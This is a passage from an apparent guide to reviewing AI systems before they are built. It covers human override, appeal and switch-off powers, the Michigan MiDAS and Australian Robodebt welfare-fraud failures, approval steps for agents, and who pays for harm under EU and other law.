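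Past failures can help developers foresee harm even when the products have little in common. Tang and colleagues built a tool that matched a digital wallet with an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The tool draws on 2,034 incidents, and GPT-4o rated its suggestions more relevant than those from a simple text search in 86% of comparisons. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings used to train the tool, which may have biased the results in its favour, though the researchers' own judgements agreed with GPT-4o's in 43 of 50 sampled cases.

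However, nobody checked whether the products later failed in the ways the matched incidents suggested, so the incidents' relevance does not show that they would recur. Incident databases also leave out systems that worked without trouble, so they can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how often it happens.

The experiments on concept comparison and AI assistance measured how many harms people listed, how plausible the harms sounded or how people felt about their work. None followed a system to see which harms occurred. A better test would give reviewers the original proposals, with names removed, for some systems that later failed and some that did not, and then count correct warnings and false alarms. This test would be harder to run on language models, because their training data probably includes accounts of the failures.

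Until someone does this, how much a panel should do about a foreseen harm depends on how much effort or sacrifice it would take to prevent. The invented city can easily specify that its software must restart payments when an investigator clears a claim, so this is worth doing even if the problem would have been rare. Giving up a useful model because honest people might stop applying for benefits would be a much greater sacrifice, so the panel should first ask some claimants whether they would stop applying.

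## Who can override, review or reverse a decision

Reviewers will miss some harms, so they also need to know who will be able to correct a mistake. Proposals often promise that a human will check the system's work, which could refer to any of four powers:

- An override is a staff member's power to set aside the system's output before it takes effect.
- An appeal is an affected person's challenge to a decision, and it goes to someone able to change that decision.
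- A reversal undoes a decision and, as far as possible, its effects.
- A switch-off stops the system for everyone.

An organisation can have one of these powers without the others. In the invented city, an investigator might be able to dismiss a flag but not restart the payment. An appeal officer might restore one claimant's money while the model keeps flagging other people for the same bad reason.

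### Who should hold each power

The invented city could assign the powers like this:

| Power | Who holds it | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The investigator who receives the file | The reason for the flag, experience of similar claims, and time to read the file before the payment stops |
| Appeal | An officer outside the benefits office | The office's evidence, the claimant's account, and authority to keep payments going until the appeal ends |
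| Reversal | A payments manager | A record of everything the flag set off, and authority to pay the same day |
| Switch-off | A named senior official outside the fraud team | Error figures from a random sample of flags, and another way to process claims |

Independence matters most for appeals, because the claimant is complaining about the office that wants the savings. An appeal officer therefore can't work alongside the people in that office, although an investigator can, provided that managers don't judge investigators by how many claims they stop.

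The official who can switch the system off needs a trigger that the city sets in advance, because without one there will always be a reason to wait another month. In the invented case, the trigger could be fewer than 12% of flags being correct, which is the break-even point if payments continue.

Appeals are hard to win without information. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) groups court cases about benefit algorithms by how much of the evidence the challengers could see. In Idaho and Arkansas, people with full access successfully challenged the systems behind their care benefits. Challengers without access failed against Indiana's automated welfare system. But in California, challengers with no access still got the state to reverse mass lockouts of unemployment claimants, so access helps but isn't strictly necessary. Lawyers with a strong case may also be better at obtaining evidence, which would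 make access look more useful than it is.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warns that people who make the final decision alongside an AI system may rely on it too much, lose track of the situation or lose their skills. After launch, investigators in the invented city who saw only flagged claims would gradually forget what ordinary ones look like. The city could prevent this by also giving them some claims that the model had not flagged.

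*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for human oversight. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. Only the human in the loop necessarily sees a claimant's case before payments stop.

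### How Michigan automated accusations of fraud

Michigan's MiDAS system made fraud findings without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, and some of the cases went back to 2007. The system did not learn from data. It followed "logic trees", which were fixed rules that the unemployment agency wrote and a contractor coded. A federal judge set out the process in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*:

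1. The software looked for discrepancies between the wages an employer had paid and what the claimant had reported.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People with online accounts had 10 days to reply, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no reply came in time, it recorded that the claimant had committed fraud on purpose. It did the same if a claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said the mistake was unintentional.
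4. It issued notices that ended any current benefits and demanded repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment. The agency then took the claimant's tax refunds and, if those were not enough, part of their wages.

The software had no way to tell a lie from a slip, even though the penalty was for lying.

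Many of the discrepancies were not real either. When the agency had only a total for someone's wages over a quarter, it could spread the total evenly across the weeks. One claimant, Khadija Cole, appeared to have earned $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. Under this method, someone who worked in April and lost their job in May would seem to have had wages while claiming benefits. A progress report from the State of Michigan (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in one group of cases to this averaging. A reviewer could have seen from the written rules that the quarterly average was a poor proxy for weekly earnings.

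### How people found out

The questionnaires did not tell people why the agency suspected them, according to the court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.* (vLex). The agency posted many questionnaires to online accounts, some of which were dormant because the system was checking claims from the previous six years. Some people never received a questionnaire.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014, the agency posted the questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She did not reply, and a year later the agency ruled that she had committed fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she used to delete the agency's emails, which is understandable because she was no longer claiming benefits.

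People who did open the notices found two with the same title and form number but different contents. Neither explained why the agency thought the error was deliberate or mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause.

The agency also sent letters to old addresses. The post office returned Michelle Davison's notice in November 2014. She gave the agency her new address in December, but it never resent the questionnaire. She said she learned of the accusation only when the government withheld her tax refund. She won a late appeal in May 2017, more than two and a half years after the first notice.

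### How many accusations were wrong

The best-known figure for MiDAS's error rate, 93%, comes from an early review of computer-decided cases. Associated Press (2017) reported it when officials had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The agency's finished review, in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed:

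- The computer had decided 40,195 of them alone, and the agency reversed 85%.
- An investigator had handled the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44%.

That makes roughly 44,000 wrongful findings of fraud. In most of them, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. The agency was wrong to accuse and penalise these people, though they often did owe money.

The 44% figure is more worrying for anyone who relies on a human check, because it means nearly half of the findings the investigators handled were still wrong. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, since they may have had a different mix of cases.

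The court case suggests why. Two contractors argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases, so automation had not injured those claimants. The judge replied that staff and software had applied the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to answer. Examiners who had to follow those rules could not correct them.

Even the agency had trouble telling who had decided what. Its witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the log listed them under "batch", the label for automatic changes. The log also showed the stages changing within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

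### Which powers Michigan lacked

The process lacked a power to override MiDAS's decisions. A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions and that an examiner review each one, but the agency chose automatic findings instead. CSG's plan would still have discouraged examiners from disagreeing with the software, because they would have needed a manager's approval to do so. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because it seemed too punitive, though that reluctance was probably the best protection claimants had.

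People could appeal, but the process was slow. FOX 17 (2016) reported a state audit showing that the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Appealing on time did not stop the agency from collecting. As the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts, the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. He had been eligible for benefits all along, and in September the agency declared its own findings "null and void".

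Reversal came late and was incomplete. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes, went bankrupt and still fail credit checks. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages because they had no other adequate remedy. A $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people followed in 2024. According to the State of Michigan (2022), an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded many who had lost money before then.

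The agency could always switch the system off. The state's Auditor General published a report on the system in June 2015, and that August, after 22 months of use, the agency turned off automatic fraud findings. Kawakami and colleagues write that the agency stopped using MiDAS, but the rest of the system kept running. The agency did not replace its 14-year-old benefits system until November 2026 (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026). Michigan has also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

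### Whether people catch a system's errors

A human reviewer between MiDAS and the claimants would have helped only if the reviewer could recognise a wrong flag. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they assume, without testing, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that these policies can make things worse by creating a false sense of security and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for a faulty tool. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

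Newer experiments mostly support his doubts. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. Requiring some of them to correct each error they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked automation.

The first result counts against a safeguard meant to prevent careless overrides. Agencies often ask staff to justify any departure from the system in writing, as a civil society participant in the study of a Dutch city's benefits tool suspected. This makes agreeing with the system the quickest way to get through cases. If the invented city wants reasons on file, it should ask for a short one whether or not the investigator agrees with the system.

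A system that is usually right poses a different problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged the output of an AI system they knew was usually but not always correct, and concludes that giving people in that position meaningful help is far from simple. The invented model is closer to the sepsis alarm because four out of five of its flags are wrong, and investigators might dismiss the good flags along with the bad ones.

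Overriding a system doesn't always improve the decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study of sentencing in which defendants' race, age, marital status and employment all helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. Another study in the review found that some judges did better than the algorithm. An agency therefore needs to count its overrides and also check whether they are right, and for whom.

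### When oversight worked

The strongest favourable evidence comes from a randomised trial of 4,681 child protection cases in one American county (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would go into foster care. The workers did not have to consult the score or follow it.

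Among children whose teams had access to the score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The workers sent more investigators to children who were being harmed and fewer to children in better health, rather than simply investigating families with high scores. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

Grimon and Mills also estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, and found that workers who had its score probably did better. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide for real families, so this evidence relies on simulation and is weaker than the rest.

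Several features probably helped. The workers had information the algorithm lacked, such as the details of the latest allegation. The score used past records that they understood, and having it seems to have freed them to think about what had changed in the family. They also discussed each case as a group. The trial can't show which of these mattered most, though access to the score improved equity more in larger teams.

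The social workers had their own information and could ignore the score, while Michigan's examiners had a rule that treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud. Investigators in the invented city would be closer to the social workers if they could phone a claimant and ask about irregular earnings before deciding.

The city could test its override without building the model. It could take old claims whose outcomes it has already verified, attach made-up flags to some of them, and ask investigators to decide which payments to stop. If investigators stopped many honest people's payments because of false flags, the override would be unlikely to work. A useful trial would take a few days of staff time.

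### The legal minimum

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR limits when organisations can make automated decisions and gives people rights after one is made. The SCHUFA ruling extended it to some credit scores. If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the result. This kind of review is closer to an appeal than an override, because it usually helps only people who ask for it.

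Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly covers overriding a system and switching it off. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The invented model would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits.

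These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). A city that started planning a model now might launch it before the first date, but it would be unwise to build it without an override and add one a year later.

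The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive grades decisions in four levels of seriousness and requires more human involvement for the more serious ones. At the top two levels, there must be specific points at which a human can intervene, and a human must make the final decision. Staff must also complete training, and at the highest level they must repeat it. At the lower two levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At every level, departments must tell people about any recourse available to them.

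The directive describes second-level effects as likely to be reversible and short-term. An official could easily put a suspended payment at that level because the department will pay the money back, but the claimant might have lost a home by then, as some people did in Michigan. Reviewers should therefore judge reversibility by what happens to the person, not by whether the office can correct its records.

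### Whether there are enough people to do the checking

None of these rules sets a minimum time for checking each case. A city could meet the wording of most of them with one overworked clerk, so reviewers should work out how many staff hours the promised check would take.

Suppose someone in the invented city has to spend an hour checking each flag before a payment stops. The model produces 1,210 flags a month, so the checks take 1,210 staff hours, or about nine full-time people with 140 working hours each. If the city hires only two, each flag gets about 14 minutes, which may not be enough to reach the claimant by phone.

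The full check is still well worth its cost under the original proposal. At €40 an hour it costs €48,400 a month, and each wrongly stopped payment costs a claimant €900. Preventing 54 of the 970 wrongful suspensions would save claimants more than the check costs.

The office might prefer to rely on appeals, which need fewer staff. If a tenth of the 970 wrongly flagged claimants appeal, the appeal officer hears 97 cases and 873 errors go unchallenged every month. Those 873 people have to wait for an investigator to reach their file, which could take six months with the city's current staff.

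Even a tenth may be optimistic. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases and another 62,784 had no appeal, so only about 7% of these findings reached a decision on appeal. People can't appeal an accusation they don't know about, and someone who has just lost their income may have more urgent things to do.

Appeals are also a misleading measure of the office's accuracy. With 97 appeals from 1,210 flags, the office might conclude that about 8% of the flags were questionable, when 80% were wrong. Thoroughly investigating a random sample of 100 flags would reveal the problem within a month.

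Human review can itself cause harm if payments stop while people wait for it. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site, reported on an audit of Michigan's unemployment agency after the pandemic. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but honest claimants waiting for review also went unpaid.

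If the invented city kept paying people during investigations, it would need much less of this review process, because the investigation would serve as the check. The city would still need appeals against the investigators' findings, but it would not need nine people to guard against suspensions it had chosen to automate.

### Approval steps for agents

An agent can take many actions between one human decision and the next, so the override has to apply to particular actions. Developers can do this with an approval step, which holds an action until a person accepts it. For the invented city's agent that handles doubtful claims, it could work like this:

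1. The agent prepares an action, such as marking a claim as incomplete.
2. The benefits software checks whether that action needs approval and, if so, holds it.
3. A clerk sees the exact action, the evidence for it and its consequences, including that the claimant's payment will stop.
4. The clerk approves, changes or rejects it. If nobody responds, the action does not happen and the payment continues.
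5. The software carries out only what the clerk approved, and records the clerk's name.

The hold should be built into the benefits software so that the agent can't skip it. Instructing the agent to ask first is weaker, because the agent might misunderstand the instruction or not recognise that it applies to a particular action. Approval should also lapse if the details change, so that a clerk's approval of a request for one payslip doesn't cover a request for six.

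Actions that people can't undo need approval most. Reading a payroll record changes nothing for the claimant, so the agent could do it freely, subject to privacy rules. It could also draft letters freely, but it should need approval to send one that accuses someone of fraud, because nobody can unsend it. Marking a claim as incomplete also counts as irreversible, even though a clerk can change the status back in seconds, because the claimant may already have missed a rent payment.

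Requiring approval for every action would be a mistake. If the agent took four actions on each of 1,210 claims, clerks would face 4,840 requests a month. At a minute each, that would take about 81 hours, and few clerks would still be reading carefully by the end. If only marking a claim as incomplete needed approval, and 400 claims got that far, clerks could spend about 12 minutes on each in the same 81 hours, enough to check whether the claimant had received the letter.

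Switching off an agent is also harder than switching off a model that only produces scores. When the agent stops, some claimants will already have letters with a ten-day deadline, and the benefits software may keep enforcing those deadlines even though no agent is reading the replies. Switching off the agent therefore has to include suspending the deadlines, and someone has to take over the unfinished claims.

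## Who pays for the harm

A loss stays with the person who suffers it unless something moves it to someone else. An appeal officer who restarts a claimant's payment, for example, does not pay the claimant's late-rent charge. In the invented city, honest claimants would lose €873,000 a month under the original proposal even if the office eventually corrected every mistake.

Several things can move a loss, and each can fail the claimant:

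- Liability law makes someone pay compensation. Where liability depends on fault, the injured person has to show that someone acted carelessly or worse. Under no-fault liability, it is enough to show that a defective product caused the harm.
- A contract divides losses between the parties that signed it. A developer might give the city an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the city's losses. The claimant signed nothing and usually can't enforce it.
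- Insurance spreads losses among everyone who pays premiums. But a liability policy pays only when the policyholder is legally liable, so it is no use to someone without a legal claim.
- A compensation fund pays people who meet its conditions, without anyone having to prove fault. Someone has to set it up and put money in it.
- Rules on proof determine who loses when the evidence is missing. If claimants must prove the error and have no records, they bear the loss even if the law is otherwise on their side.

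### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how important the last of these is. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated process to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The process spread each person's income from tax records evenly across a period, a method known as income averaging, and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

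Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January to June while truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake with quarterly wages. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for a royal commission, told ANU Reporter that he had warned in 2017 about averaging and had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

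The department did not have to show that its average was right. As Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment, recipients had to account for the discrepancy, and the department recorded a debt if they did not give it enough information. It collected these debts from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

Proving the average wrong often meant finding payslips or bank statements from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand those documents itself. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the royal commission criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of asking people to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. When they declared their income,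 nobody had told them to expect this.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### What the royal commission found

The royal commission, a public inquiry that the government set up in August 2022, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in words that Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The extracts in Beach's judgment show that officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began:

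1. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required officials to consider a person's actual fortnightly income. Averaging might therefore be inconsistent with it.
2. In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the proposal would need new legislation.
3. By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for the cabinet that did not mention averaging or any legal risk. It said that no legislation was necessary.
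4. The cabinet approved the scheme. The government expected the package containing it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, nearly three years before it ended. The department continued the scheme even though a tribunal that heard benefit appeals had repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt.

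This case is better evidence for early review than most failures, because lawyers found the flaw in the proposal, without the benefit of hindsight. It also shows the risk of relying on summaries, since anyone who read only the March draft would have missed the objection. A panel reviewing the invented city's proposal should ask to read the legal advice itself.

### Two settlements

The government cancelled or refunded the debts, and in 2021 it settled a class action for about A$112 million. The claimants had alleged that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, but many of the relevant documents became public only through the royal commission. In 2024, two class members used those documents to seek an appeal against the settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires showing that officials acted unlawfully, knew this or were reckless about it, and were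 at least reckless about the harm.

The new evidence led to a second settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. A company that helped finance the appeal receives A$35 million of the compensation.

| What happened to the person | What they can receive |
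|---|---|
| They repaid a debt based wholly on averaging, or repaid more than they turned out to owe | A$1,750 without proving any loss, or an individual assessment |
| They repaid nothing, or no more than they turned out to owe | A$1,000 if they show a loss, or an individual assessment |
| They answered a Robodebt letter, and the department based the debt on their answer | Nothing |
| They were close to someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to, and developed a psychiatric illness | An individual assessment |

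People can receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness through an individual assessment, but they have to supply evidence. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments are expected to go out by March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, so some people will have waited more than a decade.

About 116,000 people had registered for the settlement by the time of the judgment, roughly a quarter of those the government had pursued. The 2021 settlement did not require registration, and one objector argued that many affected people were unlikely to realise that this one did. The administration budget is up to A$517 per registered person, more than half the smaller fixed payment.

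The refunds and the two settlements total about A$1.4 billion. The government pays all of it, so the loss has moved from benefit recipients to taxpayers rather than to the people who designed or approved the scheme. The government may have to pay more. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reports that the government has also invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation because Centrelink, its benefits service, unlawfully suspended their payments.

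### Product liability in the EU

The misfeasance claim depended on what officials knew. EU product liability law doesn't require proof of such knowledge, because a manufacturer can be liable without being at fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this law to software. As corrected in May 2026, the directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

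Its preamble, which the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) sets out, treats AI developers as manufacturers, even if customers use the system only through the cloud. Several other parties can also be liable:

- a company that sells someone else's system under its own name
- the supplier of a defective component, such as a language model inside a larger product
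- the importer, if the manufacturer is outside the EU
- anyone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's involvement and then supplies it or puts it into service

Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. But if they present a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The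 company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

Robodebt put the burden of proof on the people with the fewest records. The directive shifts part of that burden to whoever holds the records, which is especially important when the evidence is inside a company's software.

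A directive takes effect through national law, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for passing that law. People generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone, so in a country that misses the deadline, claimants may have to rely on older rules until its parliament acts. A city should check its country's law before signing a contract.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

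The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or property damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection for people with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses from an AI agent.

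Most of what honest claimants would lose in the invented city is pure economic loss, such as a late-rent charge, which would not count. If a stopped payment made someone clinically depressed, the illness and any resulting loss of earnings could count, but the claimant would have to show that the model was defective. The developer would probably reply that the model worked as agreed and that the city chose to stop the payment. The GDPR might help more, because it gives people a separate right to compensation if an organisation breaks the regulation's rules, including its limits on automated decisions.

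The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have filled some of the remaining gaps by making fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims about discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules that October. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

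Kokalari's reply doesn't settle who compensates people. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but a claimant who has paid a late-rent charge gets none of that money. A reasonable argument against more liability is that a small developer might abandon a useful product when it can't predict what it would owe. But protecting the developer leaves the loss with the claimant, who can usually afford it even less.

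### Blaming the software, or the customer

Organisations that use AI have tried to avoid paying by blaming the system. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided one such case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline then refused the discount because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

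The airline said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. It also argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is hard to dispute the principle that an organisation is responsible for what it tells the public on its own website, whether a person or a program writes it.

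Moffatt had a screenshot of the advice and only one company to sue. People rejected by a vendor's software may have neither advantage. Derek Mobley applied for many jobs through hiring software that Workday sells to employers. His lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

A judge dismissed the first version of Mobley's lawsuit in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. In July she let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to Proskauer, a law firm, she found it plausible that employers had delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday's tools. O'Hagan's *Can AI Discriminate?* reports that she cited a rejection email sent at 1:55 a.m. She warned that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws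 in the modern era".

In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective claim (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). More than 15,000 have since joined. In 2026, she refused another request to dismiss claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

Workday is trying to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings of 10 November. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" and says that each employer switches on and configures the features. It also argues that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether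 the tools discriminated or whether Workday must pay.

Workday may be right about the evidence, but applicants have no easy way to find out whether software scored them. SCHUFA similarly told OQ that its clients made the decisions, while withholding how it had calculated the score. In the invented city, the software could record each claimant's score, the model version and who acted on the flag. The city could give claimants this record when it tells them about an investigation. Developers can easily add this record-keeping at the start, but adding it later won't recover records the software never made.

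### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also fall on an employee. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes how people blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, though that person had little control over it. She compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

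One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the panel that had misled them. An investigator in the invented city could be in a similar position after clearing a claim whose payment never restarted.

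The operator is sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had a clear duty to watch the road, but Uber had designed a job that required staying alert for hours while doing almost nothing, and punishing only the driver would leave that job unchanged.

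The person blamed for harm may not be the one who has to pay for it. Employers are often liable for what their staff do at work, and Beach thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the Australian government liable for its officials' conduct. But the crumple zone can affect who pays if a contract makes the customer responsible for human review. A developer could then argue that the city's investigators should have caught the error, even if each had only 14 minutes per flag. The EU directive limits this defence by keeping the manufacturer fully liable to the injured person when a defective product and someone else's mistake together cause the injury.

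### What a pre-build review can settle

A review panel can't change liability law, but it can ask the city to name, before anyone is harmed, who would pay. The benefits office is the obvious choice because it expects the savings. If it had to cover all of the honest claimants' losses, its monthly gain of €298,500 from the original proposal would become a deficit, and a budget officer would see the harm in the accounts. The office would still have a net gain if payments continued during investigations.

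Charging the office would make it lose money each time it clears someone, so managers might press investigators to find some fault with a claim. The city would need someone outside the office to recheck a sample of the findings against claimants, and appeals would have to stay independent.

The method of payment affects the budget too. If claimants had to apply and only a tenth did, the office would pay €87,300 a month and the original proposal would appear to make a surplus of €211,200, while the other 873 people would get nothing. The software should therefore trigger a payment automatically when an investigator clears a claim.

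However, a flat payment alone would be unfair. In the earlier example, 19 out of 20 wrongly flagged claimants lost €300 each, and the twentieth was evicted and lost €12,300. Paying everyone the average loss of €900 would give most of them too much and leave the evicted household €11,400 short. The city could instead pay €300 automatically, at a cost of €291,000 a month, and reserve €582,000 for larger claims. Two-thirds of the budget would then be reserved for about one household in twenty. A panel that saw those figures might reasonably ask why the city planned to compensate people for evictions instead of preventing them.

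Redress takes public money away from other services, but without it the loss falls on claimants, who have less money and did not choose the system. A stronger objection is that budgeting for redress can make harm look like an ordinary running cost. To guard against this, the city could require the official with the power to switch the system off to do so when redress exceeds a set monthly amount.

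Contract terms determine how much the city can recover from the developer. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, recommends asking vendors how they test for bias and requiring contractual assurances about discrimination and data transparency. For the invented city, a useful contract would also include:

- a maximum false-positive rate, measured on a random sample that the city checks
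- an indemnity for losses above that rate, and proof of insurance that covers them
- access to scores, logs and model versions for claimants' appeals and court cases
- a duty to tell the city before changing the model
- no clause that shifts the developer's errors to the city merely because an investigator approved a flag

The city should compare any cap on the developer's liability with the possible losses. Suppose the developer promises a false-positive rate of 10% but delivers 15%. The model would wrongly flag another 485 honest claimants a month, costing them €436,500 under the original proposal. If the contract capped the developer's liability at €300,000, these losses would reach the cap in about three weeks. If payments continued, the extra loss would be €48,500 a month and would take about six months to reach the same cap.

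Even a generous indemnity would cover only the developer's failures. If the model met its promised error rate, the city itself would have to pay for the harm from the 970 wrongly stopped payments, because it had agreed to that rate and chosen to stop them.

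## How proposals are selected, questioned and scored

An organisation with hundreds of AI proposals a year can't spend weeks on each one. Someone has to pick out those that need close attention, question the teams behind them, and turn the answers into a decision or a list of safeguards. Microsoft does this with three triggers and a central team of specialists. Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, and the Situate AI Guidebook, written for US public agencies, relies on structured discussion.

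### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft has run a special review for high-impact uses of AI since 2019. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a project needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first
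- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a safety alarm in a factory might if it failed
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras that analyse people in public places could restrict the right to assemble

Because the criteria include misuse, a team can't avoid review by promising to use its system only for good purposes. The hypothetical benefits model would meet the first criterion because it could stop someone's income, and anyone could see that without knowing its error rate.

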